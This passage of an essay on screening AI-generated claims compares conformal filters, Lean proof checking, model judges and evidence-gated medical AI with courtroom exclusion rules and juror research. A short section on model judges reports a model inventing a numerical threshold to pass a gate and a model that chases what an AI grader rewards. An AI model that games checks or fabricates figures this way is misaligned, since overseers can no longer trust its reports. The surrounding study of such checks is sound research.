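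The guarantee also depends on how accurately the calibration answers are marked. Mohri and Hashimoto marked the answers themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier marking by crowd workers. They counted subjective statements as correct. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows a language model to mark each claim by whether a reference text supports it. If the marker makes mistakes, a 90% guarantee means only that 90% of answers will contain no claim the marker would mark as false.

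### What the thresholds delete

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filtering method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three collections. Only about 25% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims, and raising this to about 80% meant deleting around half of the sub-claims. When asked about John Estes, for instance, GPT-4 listed four men of that name, and the filter left only the blues musician. For questions that people had typed into Google, an improvement of about 15 percentage points required removing a quarter of the content. For mathematics problems, a similar improvement required removing about a tenth. A newer model would make fewer errors, so the filter would have less to remove.

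A filter of this kind cannot correct a claim or add a missing one. It can meet its target by returning nothing, because an empty answer contains no false statements. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that filters with strict targets often returned empty or useless answers in systems that give the model a reference text along with the question. They recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

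Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when exchangeability fails. In one experiment, they set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4 and then applied it to claims from a smaller open model. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, most sharply in mathematics. In another, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones of the kind a model might produce. The more claims they replaced, the further the results fell below the target.

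Adding false claims to the calibration answers as well returned the results to the target, but only when the proportion of false claims was high enough, and many more answers then came out empty. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how often the model will go wrong in a new setting before relying on the filter there. In practice, this means marking fresh answers whenever the model or its users change.

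Deleting claims one by one causes another problem in a chain of reasoning. If step 4 depends on step 3, removing step 3 leaves step 4 without support, even if both steps are true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to address this problem, and calls the original scoring "independent" because it evaluates each claim separately.

### Formal proof

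In mathematics, a program can check the reasoning itself. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Reviewers therefore don't have to estimate an error rate or trust whoever wrote the proof. This closes what the Supreme Court in *Joiner* called the analytical gap, at least between the assumptions and the conclusion.

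AI developers now use this check on new results. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal model, which also translated each argument into Lean. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena.

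OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. A human reader can easily overlook a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel catches this kind of error because the step containing it does not follow from the one before.

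The way the check works is a better reason to trust it than the three withdrawals, which are weak evidence by themselves. All three came from one error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single random error would more likely than not have fallen among the manuscripts without code.

The kernel certifies the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians, counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the October release. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but smaller result. OpenAI had not claimed that the code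 covered more, but a reader who saw only that the manuscript came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

A formal statement can also look right but not mean what its author intended. In Lean, if you subtract 5 from 3 using the natural numbers, which have no negatives, the answer is 0. A formula that relies on ordinary subtraction therefore changes meaning if its author picks the wrong kind of number. Someone might also define a type of object so strictly that no such object exists. Any theorem about all objects of that type is then true, and its proof will pass, but the theorem is uninformative because it applies to nothing.

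A Lean file can also contain an extra axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove, although Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The kernel is a program and can have bugs, and its developers fixed a soundness bug in 2026. According to Xena, Lean code provides an important signal, but code written by an AI needs some tests first. Nobody had systematically applied these tests to the October manuscripts when the post appeared in November.

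Even so, the check greatly reduces the reader's work. An expert can compare the formal statement and its definitions with the paper instead of following a long proof line by line. The expert must know both the subject and the formal language. The comparison matters most when one model has written both the paper and the code, because a misunderstanding of the problem can then appear in both.

Some systems use a looser version of the same idea for calculations that nobody has written in Lean. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a platform for scientific work on which a model proposes a derivation one step at a time. A program tries to confirm each step by algebra, and then by substituting random numbers. Suppose a model gets the last sign wrong and writes that (*a* − *b*)² equals *a*² − 2*ab* − *b*². With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the left side is 1 and the right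 side is −7, so the equation is false.

The program can return four results: verified, numerically supported, inconclusive or failed. IdeaHorizon found that a model overturns correct steps if it treats "inconclusive" as "failed". Other gates also have to handle claims that a checker cannot decide, and a gate with only two outcomes must count each of these claims as good or bad.

Formal checking works only for claims that can be stated in a formal language. Lean could verify an expert's calculation of how much of a chemical a worker absorbed, given assumptions about exposure, but it could not establish that the assumptions were true or that the chemical caused the worker's illness.

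### Another model as judge

Many claims have no record behind them and no formal version, but a developer can still ask a second language model whether they are sound. This is the most flexible kind of check because a model will answer almost any question, though how reliable the answer is depends on the question.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For each of the remaining 92 pairs, a model had to pick the proposal the researchers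 preferred.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Random guessing would score 60% or better about one time in 25, so even the best result is only modest evidence of skill. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, which is too wide to rank the models reliably. Still, strength on general tests does not seem to guarantee good judgment of research.

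The likelihood ratio from the law of relevance roughly indicates how much weight a gate should give to a preference between proposals. If a model judge is right 60% of the time, its preference has a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The ratio for a researcher who is right 77% of the time is about 3.3. The model's preference is relevant evidence, but it is too weak to justify hiding a proposal from someone who could read it.

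The gap may mean less than it seems to. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each did so. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that neither side had a fair chance to think. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web.

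The researchers' scores are also an uncertain standard. Their agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and 68% among the confident judgments they made afterwards. Nobody carried out the projects to see which would succeed. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 1,099 machine learning proposals, but its labels also come from opinions, namely the soundness scores that reviewers gave the papers behind the proposals. A perfect score on either test would show that a model can predict what experts think.

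Model judges can also respond to things unrelated to a claim. Gupta gave GPT-4o two explanations of the same credit card recommendation and asked which was more useful. One contained only claims that had passed VerityGate, and the other came from a model that had seen only a summary of the data. The judge read each of 150 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. It chose whichever explanation came first in 83% of the 300 calls and reported an average confidence of 0.91.

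According to the totals, the judge picked whichever explanation came first in about 99 of the pairs, so its choice changed when the order was reversed. In the other 51 or so, it picked the same explanation both times, usually the one that had not gone through the gate. Gupta did not show the judge the optimiser's data, so it could not tell which explanation was accurate. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how well a model can check facts. It does show that a developer who asks for a general preference only once, in one order, may mostly be measuring the effect of the order.

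Model judges do better with a narrower question and a reference text to check against. Chen and colleagues used models to score individual claims for a conformal filter, and found that the filter kept more true claims when the scoring model was given the reference text. Asking for a numerical score worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging several scores helped. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a larger model reliably improved results. A small model trained only to judge whether one text supports another matched or outperformed the large ones with less than a hundredth of the computation.

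A model under review tends to supply whatever the judge looks for. IdeaHorizon describes a case in which a gate required a numerical threshold and the model invented one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly.

A developer can partly compensate for a weak judge by using it only to produce scores and setting the cutoff with marked answers, as a conformal filter does. The filter then has a known error rate even if the judge is mediocre, though it removes more true claims than it would with a better judge. This works for a biography, where someone can look up the facts and mark each sentence. For a research proposal, it would guarantee agreement with a panel of researchers who agreed with each other only about half the time before they talked.

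## Distrust of the fact-finder

Courts sometimes withhold evidence because of who will hear it. A defendant's criminal record, for example, is usually accurate and easy to prove, but judges often keep it from the jury because jurors may misuse it. A gate that withholds AI conclusions for the same reason assumes that readers may misuse them, and researchers can test that assumption.

James Bradley Thayer, who described evidence law as a set of exceptions to free proof, also called it "the child of the jury". He thought its main purpose was to protect untrained jurors from misjudging evidence. Dufraimont summarises the historical support that the legal historian John Langbein gives for this view. Until 1670, English judges could fine or imprison jurors who acquitted someone the judges thought guilty. After that, they could still reject a verdict, argue with the jury about it and send the jurors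 back to reconsider. Judges lost most of these powers between the mid-eighteenth and late nineteenth centuries, as lawyers took control of trials, and the modern law of evidence developed over roughly the same period. Langbein thinks courts began to filter what juries heard because they could no longer correct bad verdicts.

If Langbein is right, a gate matters most when nobody can correct the reader's decision. An AI model that drafts a payment for a person to approve needs less protection from bad evidence than one that sends the money itself.

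### Two ways to misuse a criminal record

Suppose a man on trial for robbery has an earlier robbery conviction. The earlier conviction is some evidence against him, because people who have robbed before are more likely to rob than people who have not, but jurors may give it too much weight. If the other evidence leaves a juror 60% sure of his guilt, and the correct likelihood ratio for the earlier conviction is 2, the juror should end up 75% sure. A juror who treats the ratio as 10 will end up about 94% sure and may well convict.

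Jurors may also decide on an improper ground. A juror who is 75% sure of a man's guilt should acquit, because the law requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. She may convict anyway, because she thinks he deserves more punishment for the first robbery, or because wrongly jailing a known robber seems less terrible than wrongly jailing someone with a clean record. This juror has weighed the evidence correctly but has lowered the standard of proof. FindLaw's *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense* reports that Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans, who studied how criminal records affect trials, concluded that a record has this effect on jurors.

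Good statistics on reoffending might help a juror who gives too much weight to a defendant's criminal record, but not one who no longer minds convicting on weak proof.

### The dispute over Rule 609

American prosecutors generally may not use a past crime to argue that the defendant is the sort of person who commits crimes. But if the defendant testifies, Rule 609 allows them to bring up some past convictions to suggest that he is a liar. If the crime did not involve dishonesty, the judge must first find that the conviction's value as evidence of his truthfulness outweighs its prejudicial effect.

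On May 7, 2026, the federal advisory committee on evidence rules voted 7–2 to recommend a stricter test, under which the evidence's probative value would have to substantially outweigh its prejudicial effect. The test would favor exclusion as strongly as Rule 403 favors admission.

According to Furman, the committee acted because many courts had misapplied the existing test by admitting convictions that were inflammatory or resembled the crime on trial, such as the earlier robbery in the example. Higher courts rarely correct these rulings, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a defendant can appeal such a ruling only if he testifies. A defendant who stays silent to keep his record out therefore gives up the appeal, and the jury never hears his account.

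The stricter test is not yet in force. The Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) unanimously recommended it to the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts. But according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, the Conference's senior executive arm intervened, and the Justice Department abruptly withdrew its support after voting for the change in May.

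### What jurors misjudge

Research on jurors and criminal records gives the committee only partial support. In two Canadian studies from the 1970s, past convictions strongly influenced how people judged guilt after reading short case descriptions. A later Canadian simulation found no effect on individual verdicts. In a British simulation, a recent conviction for a similar crime made mock jurors more likely to think the defendant guilty, but a conviction for a different kind of crime may have made them less likely to. If jurors condemned anyone with a record, both kinds of conviction would have made them more likely to think the defendant guilty.

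These studies are also hard to interpret because a criminal record is relevant evidence, so jurors who convict more often after hearing about one may be giving it too much weight or only the weight it deserves. Dufraimont concludes that the studies suggest improper influence without clearly establishing it.

Many judges and scholars have defended the hearsay rule as a protection against jurors who would overrate second-hand remarks. The evidence that jurors do this is poor, and mock-jury experiments suggest that they already give hearsay little weight. The judges who developed the rule in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries worried less about jurors than about the absent speaker, who had not taken an oath and whom nobody could cross-examine.

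Thayer's explanation works much better for confessions. People generally believe that an innocent suspect would confess only under torture, but false confessions are not rare even without it. Among the first 130 wrongful convictions that DNA testing exposed in the United States, false confessions contributed to 27% and mistaken eyewitnesses to 78%. These figures don't measure how often jurors misjudge confessions, because they come only from trials that went wrong. But together with the research on what people believe, they identify a particular mistake, believing a false confession, and explain why jurors make it.

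Jurors also struggle with statistics, science and other expert evidence, though judges often have trouble with science too. These difficulties do not make jurors bad fact-finders in general. A study of thousands of American criminal trials in the 1950s found that the judge agreed with the jury's verdict 75% of the time, and that the jury was more lenient in most of the disagreements. Agreement does not prove that either was right, but later research has consistently found that the strength of the evidence affects verdicts more than anything else.

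Dufraimont concludes that jurors' competence varies with the type of evidence, so each rule needs its own justification. The same reasoning applies to AI. A developer who says that users cannot judge a model's output has not yet justified a gate, because a user may easily notice a bad restaurant recommendation but miss a false legal citation.

### Asking people to ignore what they have heard

Judges often instruct jurors to ignore something they have heard, or to use it for one purpose only. Most lawyers doubt that this works. One court said that "if you throw a skunk into the jury box", you cannot instruct the jury not to smell it. If jurors could disregard evidence when told to, courts would have less need to exclude it.

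Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), argues that instructions to jurors about evidence probably work, though imperfectly. He lists 33 published experiments with mock jurors, and their results vary widely. In an early study, telling jurors to disregard the fact that a defendant had car insurance led them to award higher damages. In a 1973 study at the London School of Economics, an instruction to disregard a past conviction completely removed the conviction's effect.

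Whether jurors disregard evidence can also depend on why it was excluded. In a 1997 experiment, Kassin and Sommers told mock jurors to disregard a wiretap recording. Those who heard that the recording was unreliable did so, but those who heard that the police had obtained it illegally did so less consistently. The second group may have understood the instruction but been unwilling to ignore good evidence just because the police had broken the law.

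Steblay and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled the results of 48 studies. They found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after judges told jurors to ignore it, although jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason.

An instruction can reduce the influence of evidence without eliminating it. Some experiments compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither. Sklansky points out that this comparison shows whether the instruction works perfectly. To find out whether it works at all, researchers need a group that heard the evidence without the instruction.

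Most of the experiments also leave out deliberation, during which jurors can remind one another to disregard evidence. In a 1994 experiment, an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared fully effective for jurors who deliberated but only partly effective for those who did not. Other experiments used instructions that made little sense. In one, a judge told jurors to use a past conviction only to help identify the robber, which invited the inference the law is meant to prevent.

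In six of the experiments on Sklansky's list, jurors were told to use a past conviction only for a limited purpose, usually to judge whether the defendant was truthful. The instruction failed or backfired in all six. Several of these experiments have the flaws that Sklansky describes, so the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Still, jurors may find it easier to ignore a fact altogether than to use it for one inference and ignore it for another, which is what Rule 609 requires of them.

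A developer who labels a doubtful claim instead of blocking it relies on readers in a similar way. If readers resemble mock jurors, the label will reduce but not eliminate the claim's influence, and will probably work better if it explains what is wrong with the claim.

### Judges have some of the same weaknesses

Frederick Schauer, in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law* (2006), argues that Thayer and his followers were wrong to tie the rules so closely to the jury. Judges have many of the same mental weaknesses as jurors, and they often overestimate their ability to overcome them. He concludes that at least some exclusionary rules should also bind a judge who decides a case alone, which matters more as jury trials become less common.

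Experiments with judges support Schauer's premise. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave judges written cases, some of which contained information they were not allowed to use. The judges had difficulty ignoring a settlement demand, a lawyer-client conversation, and the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped. They did better at some tasks, such as deciding whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search without considering what the search had found.

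In *Altering Attention in Adjudication*, the same researchers, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, later found that judges' willingness to ignore inadmissible evidence depended on how serious the crime was and how badly the police had behaved. They also found that judges thought an expert more credible when lawyers presented a second expert with similar but weaker credentials.

One practical reply to Schauer is that a judge who sits alone has the same problem as a continental judge, because she usually has to see evidence before she can exclude it. Damaška says that exclusionary rules often have little force in such trials because nobody can "unbite" the apple of knowledge. A court could avoid the problem by having a different judge rule on admissibility.

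Damaška also argues that if judges are just as inclined as jurors to reason that a man with a criminal record must be guilty, distrust of juries cannot explain why courts exclude such records. Dufraimont disagrees. In her view, a rule needs only to correct a known error and make verdicts more accurate, which it can do even if the trial judge would make the same error. Legislators and appeal courts write most such rules, and they can consult research that a trial judge has no time to read. The trial judge then applies the rule whether or not it matches her own instincts.

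This defence does not cover decisions that rest on the judge's own estimate. When a judge weighs a conviction's value against its prejudicial effect under Rule 609, she has to predict how jurors will react and decide how they ought to react. Dufraimont accepts that this kind of discretion is hard to justify unless judges evaluate the evidence better than jurors do. The stricter version of Rule 609 would change the required balance between value and prejudice, but judges would still do the weighing.

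AI systems can screen out misleading claims by fixed rules or case by case. A developer who has measured which claims mislead users can write a rule against them, and a program can apply it without understanding why it works. To decide case by case which claims are too misleading to show, a model needs better judgment than the reader.

### People as readers of AI claims

To justify a gate for human readers on Thayer's grounds, a developer has to show that people believe a model's false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) provides some relevant evidence. In its experiments, 19 language models tried to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people on political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Additional training made the models as much as 51% more persuasive, and different prompts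 made them as much as 27% more persuasive. These methods worked largely by getting the models to present more information. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

If people reliably noticed false claims and held them against the models, the drop in accuracy should have reduced the models' influence. Any such reduction was too small to cancel the gain. But the experiments measured changes of opinion and did not test whether people could tell which claims were false. Someone who changes her mind after hearing twenty claims, five of them false, may have been persuaded by the other fifteen.

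Political opinions also make it hard to tell when a reader has made a mistake. A more direct test would use questions with known answers and compare readers who see all of a model's claims, none of them, or only those that pass a check. Researchers have run this kind of comparison with a language model as the reader.

### Models as readers

*Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (Zhang, Catalano and colleagues, 2026) studies medical AI systems in which a language model consults specialised programs before making a diagnosis. In one task, the model looks at a photograph of the back of the eye and decides whether the patient has glaucoma. Three programs each outline the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, the hollow in the disc's centre. They report the ratio of the cup's height to the disc's. A high ratio is a sign of glaucoma. A program that draws the outline in the wrong place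 still reports a precise-looking number.

Zhang and colleagues found that these errors often led the model to misdiagnose cases that it had got right without help. When all three readings were accurate, the model was right 83% of the time. With one wrong reading, its accuracy fell to 61%, and with more than one it fell below 50%. The model always received three readings, so the length of its input cannot explain the decline.

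Their remedy, which they call context-independent evidence governance, follows the division between judge and jury:

1. Each program's result goes on a card that shows both the ratio and the outline, drawn over the original photograph.
2. A checker compares the cards with the photograph and with one another, and decides which to admit. It does not see the reader's reasoning or provisional answer, so it cannot favour cards that agree with them.
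3. The reader makes the diagnosis from the photograph and the admitted cards.

The checker and the reader are copies of the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with no extra training. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on children's chest X-rays and on medical exam questions. For the X-rays, other programs supplied findings and reports. For the exam questions, the cards contained passages from reference works.

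### Seeing less and seeing better

A gate can help a reader by picking out the better evidence. It can also help by reducing the amount of evidence, which may matter for a reader who is easily distracted. Comparing a gated reader with one who sees everything mixes these two effects. Zhang and colleagues separate them with a random gate, which admits as many cards in each case as the real checker but chooses them by chance.

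They measure the value of a set of cards *A* by how much it changes the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer *y* in case *x*:

*v*(*A*) = log *q*(*y* | *x*, *A*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)

The cards' value is positive if they raise this probability and negative if they lower it. For example, a drop from 60% to 30% gives a value of log 0.5, or about −0.69. A reader who could ignore any card would never do worse for having seen it, but a language model cannot reliably ignore a card.

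Writing *I* for the average value of the cards that a gate admits, the total gain from using the checker is

*I*(checker) − *I*(all) = [*I*(random) − *I*(all)] + [*I*(checker) − *I*(random)].

The first bracket is the gain from seeing less, and the second is the gain from seeing better. The same subtraction works with the accuracy figures:

| What the reader sees | Glaucoma | Chest X-rays | Exam questions |
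|---|---|---|---|
| No cards | 63.6% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| All cards | 62.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |
| Random cards, same number as the checker admits | 63.7% | 80.3% | 71.8% |
| Only the cards the checker rejects | 65.9% | 57.9% | 69.7% |
| Only the cards the checker admits | 73.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |

For glaucoma, the checker improved accuracy by 10.3 percentage points over showing everything, with 1.0 point from seeing less and 9.3 from seeing better. For chest X-rays, seeing less lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and seeing better raised it by 3.4, for a total gain of 1.6. For exam questions, seeing less lowered accuracy by about half a point and seeing better raised it by about one, for a total gain of only about half a point. The checker was therefore most useful where the programs made the most mistakes.

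The percentages for glaucoma and X-rays are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for sick and healthy patients. Showing all the cards turned 178 of the 400 glaucoma diagnoses from right to wrong, yet balanced accuracy fell by less than one point. The cards must also have corrected enough other diagnoses to offset most of the loss on this measure, so the 178 errors alone give an exaggerated idea of how harmful the cards were.

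On exam questions, a reader who saw only the cards that the checker had rejected scored 69.7%, compared with 65.0% for a reader who saw none. Many of those rejections were therefore mistakes. On X-rays, the reader did worse with the rejected cards than with no cards, so there was good reason to reject them.

Zhang and colleagues also show how to estimate, before running a gate, the gain from seeing better. They measure each card's value, *v*, by itself and check whether the gate tends to admit the valuable cards. The gain is approximately *K* × Cov(*a*, *v*) averaged over cases, where *K* is the number of cards in a case and *a* is 1 for an admitted card and 0 for a rejected one. The covariance is positive if admitted cards tend to have higher values.

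Suppose three cards have values of 0.3, 0 and −0.6. Their average is −0.1, so a gate that admits only the first card gains 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4 over choosing one card at random, and the formula gives the same answer. The formula is exact when the gate admits one card or all of them, but otherwise it ignores how cards affect one another. In a test on 483 variations of the glaucoma gate, the predicted and measured gains had a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

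### Can a checker be a copy of the reader?

Zhang and colleagues used one model both to make readings and to check them, and the checks helped, even though a checker that makes the same mistakes as the reader should be of little use. Among patients with glaucoma, the checker admitted 87% of the accurate readings and 19% of the wrong ones, so its approval had a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. The ratio was about 3.5 among patients without glaucoma, and 1 for the judges who could not tell flawed psychology studies from sound ones.

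The copy acting as checker had to decide whether an outline matched a photograph, while the copy acting as reader had to make a diagnosis with a misleading number in front of it. A model can apparently do the first task fairly well and still fail at the second. The checker did worse without the photograph, admitting 27% of the wrong readings for patients with glaucoma and 31% for patients without glaucoma, compared with 19% and 22% when it could see the photograph.

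Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the reader called the programs itself and judged their results while making the diagnosis. Its balanced accuracy on glaucoma was 60.6%, compared with 73.0% with a separate checker. This supports separating the tasks, but the reader in this version also saw the programs' raw output instead of the cards, so the separation may not explain the whole difference. On chest X-rays, the difference between the two designs was not statistically significant.

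### When distrust justifies a gate

To justify a gate, a developer needs evidence that the intended reader makes a specific mistake with a specific kind of claim. Courts have such evidence for coerced confessions but not for hearsay. Zhang and colleagues have it for wrong eye measurements, but only with one small model as the reader. An eye specialist who can see that an outline is in the wrong place might gain nothing from the same gate, and would lose the accurate measurements that the checker blocks. A developer should therefore test for the mistake again when the reader changes, including when a newer model replaces an older one.

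The developer must also show that the checker does not make the same mistake as the reader. A copy of the reader can meet this condition when it can compare the claim with outside evidence, such as a photograph, a database or a source document. It is much less likely to meet it when the danger is a persuasive argument with a hidden flaw, because it has only the argument to examine and may accept it just as the reader did.

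## Limited attention as a reason to exclude good evidence

A judge can have a reason to exclude good evidence even when the jury never misjudges anything. Studying evidence takes effort, and a juror who finds an easy item may settle for it and skip a harder but more informative one. If the judge excludes the easy item, the juror might study the harder one. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) develops this idea mathematically. Its juror is "prejudiced" in the literal sense of judging beforehand, because she relies on what she already believed instead of examining the evidence.

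### The speed of a car

In an example from Lester and colleagues, a juror must decide whether a car in an accident was going faster than 50 miles per hour. At the start, she thinks every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A wrong verdict carries a penalty of 100, and a correct one carries none. She can study two items of evidence, which the paper leaves abstract. The first, which could be a short statement, takes 5 units of effort and reveals whether the speed was between 0 and 20. The second, which could be a technical analysis, takes 35 units and reveals whether the speed was between 10 and 50.

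If she studies neither, she is wrong half the time. If she studies only the statement, there is a 20% chance that it puts the speed below 20, which settles the question. Otherwise the speed was between 20 and 100, and three eighths of that range is below 50. She therefore rules that the car was going faster than 50, and is wrong with probability 3/8. Her overall risk of error is 0.8 × 3/8 = 30%.

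If she studies only the analysis, it has a 40% chance of settling the question. Otherwise the speed was below 10 or above 50. She rules that it was above 50, and she is wrong with probability 1/6. Her overall risk of error is 0.6 × 1/6 = 10%. The two items together cover every speed from 0 to 50, so she is never wrong if she studies both.

| What the juror studies | Risk of error | Society's payoff | Effort | Juror's payoff |
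|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 30% | −30 | 5 | −35 |
| Analysis only | 10% | −10 | 35 | −45 |
| Both | 0% | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Neither | 50% | −50 | 0 | −50 |

Lester and colleagues leave the juror's effort out of society's payoff because they assume that her effort matters very little compared with a correct verdict. Society would therefore like her to study both items. But once she plans to read the statement, studying the analysis too would take another 35 in effort and reduce her expected loss by only 30, so she studies the statement alone. If the judge excludes the statement, she can either study the analysis, for a payoff of −45, or study nothing, for −50. She studies the analysis, and the risk of a wrong verdict falls from 30% to 10%.

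### Better evidence can deserve exclusion

Suppose the statement revealed less, only whether the speed was between 0 and 10. Studying it alone would leave the juror with a 40% risk of error and a payoff of −45. Studying both items would still remove the risk of error and give her a payoff of −40, so she would study both. The judge should admit this weak statement, even though he should exclude the more informative one that covers 0 to 20. He should also admit a very strong statement that covers 0 to 45, because the juror would rely on it alone and be wrong only 5% of the time. Even if the judge always makes the best choice, the risk of error goes from 0% to 10% to 5% as the statement becomes more informative.

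The same reasoning applies to more able jurors. If most jurors could learn from a statement only whether the speed was below 10, but an unusually able juror could tell whether it was below 20, the judge would have a reason to hide the statement only from the able juror.

Whether to exclude the statement also depends on the other evidence. If the statement were the only item, excluding it could only hurt. Lester and colleagues prove that exclusion cannot help when each item makes the others more valuable, provided that studying one does not make the others harder to study. For example, a key from the defendant's pocket means little until someone shows that it opens the victim's door. Exclusion can help when items partly replace each other, like a toll record and a parking ticket that both place the defendant's car in New York. Lester and colleagues expect more of this overlap when two opposing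 sides gather the evidence, and suggest that this is one reason common-law courts exclude prejudicial evidence and continental courts mostly do not.

Lester and colleagues favour broad discretion for judges over fixed rules because so much depends on the details of a case. However, their theory assumes that the judge already knows how much effort each item of evidence takes to study and how much it tends to reveal, while a real judge would have to guess both.

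The idea also applies outside courts. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) finds that someone who only wants to help a decision-maker may still do better by withholding information. For instance, a teacher can get a student to pay more attention to the most important parts of a subject by leaving out other parts.

### Posner and Stein on the cost of evidence

The American judge Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, starts from the cost of running trials. In his account, a court should minimise

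*C*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*S* + *c*(*x*),

where *x* is the amount of evidence, *p* is the probability of a wrong outcome, *S* is what is at stake, and *c* is the cost of the evidence. If one case in ten goes wrong and the average stakes are $100,000, errors cost $10,000 per case. The court should keep adding evidence until the next item would cost more than it saves in errors. Posner reads Rule 403, which weighs the value of evidence against its dangers, as a comparison of this kind.

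He also argues that too much evidence can overload a jury. He models the net contribution of *x* items of evidence to accuracy as *b*₁*x* − *b*₂*x*², where *b*₁ measures how much each item informs the jury and *b*₂ measures how quickly confusion builds up. If *b*₁ is 10 and *b*₂ is 1, the contribution peaks at 25 with five items and drops to 16 with eight. In this example, each item after the fifth makes the verdict less accurate, even if it costs nothing.

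Posner wants to spare jurors difficult material, whereas Lester and colleagues would remove easy material to make jurors work harder. They disagree partly because they treat the juror's effort differently. In the car example, the expected loss from error plus the juror's effort is 35 for the statement alone and 40 for both items. If her effort counts in full, she has already made the best choice, so the judge has no reason to interfere. Exclusion is justified only if the verdict matters much more to other people than the effort matters to her.

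Stein (2013), in *Inefficient Evidence*, would exclude whole categories of evidence that are hard to evaluate. He takes the different probabilities that a category of evidence could reasonably suggest and calls their average the "signal" and the distance from the average to the extremes the "noise". An official weather report might suggest probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8. Hearsay from an unknown speaker could suggest almost any probability. If its probabilities cluster around 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, the ratio is 0.5/0.35, or about 1.4. Stein would exclude evidence with a ratio below 2.

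This measure has a serious flaw, because the ratio changes if you reverse the claim. Stein gives the example of a man with three perjury convictions who supplies an alibi for his brother. The probability that the alibi is true might be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, which gives a ratio of 2. The probability that it is false is then 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, which gives a ratio of 8, although the evidence is the same.

Stein's argument for fixed rules does not depend on the ratio. Suppose the rules cost $1 million to write and save $10 per case. A court system with a million cases a year recovers the cost in just over five weeks, while one with 100,000 cases needs a year. Stein therefore thinks that Posner's case-by-case balancing would suit a small system but be too expensive for a large one. An AI system that answers millions of questions resembles the large system in scale. But a program can weigh each case much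 more cheaply than a judge can, so a uniform rule saves less.

### When removing the easy item backfires

Excluding the statement helps only if the juror then studies the analysis. Suppose the analysis took 45 units of effort instead of 35. Without the statement, she would get −55 from studying the analysis and −50 from guessing, so she would guess. Exclusion would raise the risk of error from 30% to 50%.

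The example also assumes that she decides in advance what to study. Suppose instead that she can read the statement and then decide whether to study the analysis. If the statement does not settle the question, she faces a 3/8 chance of error, an expected loss of 37.5. Studying the analysis would remove that loss for 35, so she studies it and is never wrong. Excluding the statement would then raise the risk of error from 0% to 10%.

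The following table shows how exclusion changes the risk of error as the analysis becomes harder to study.

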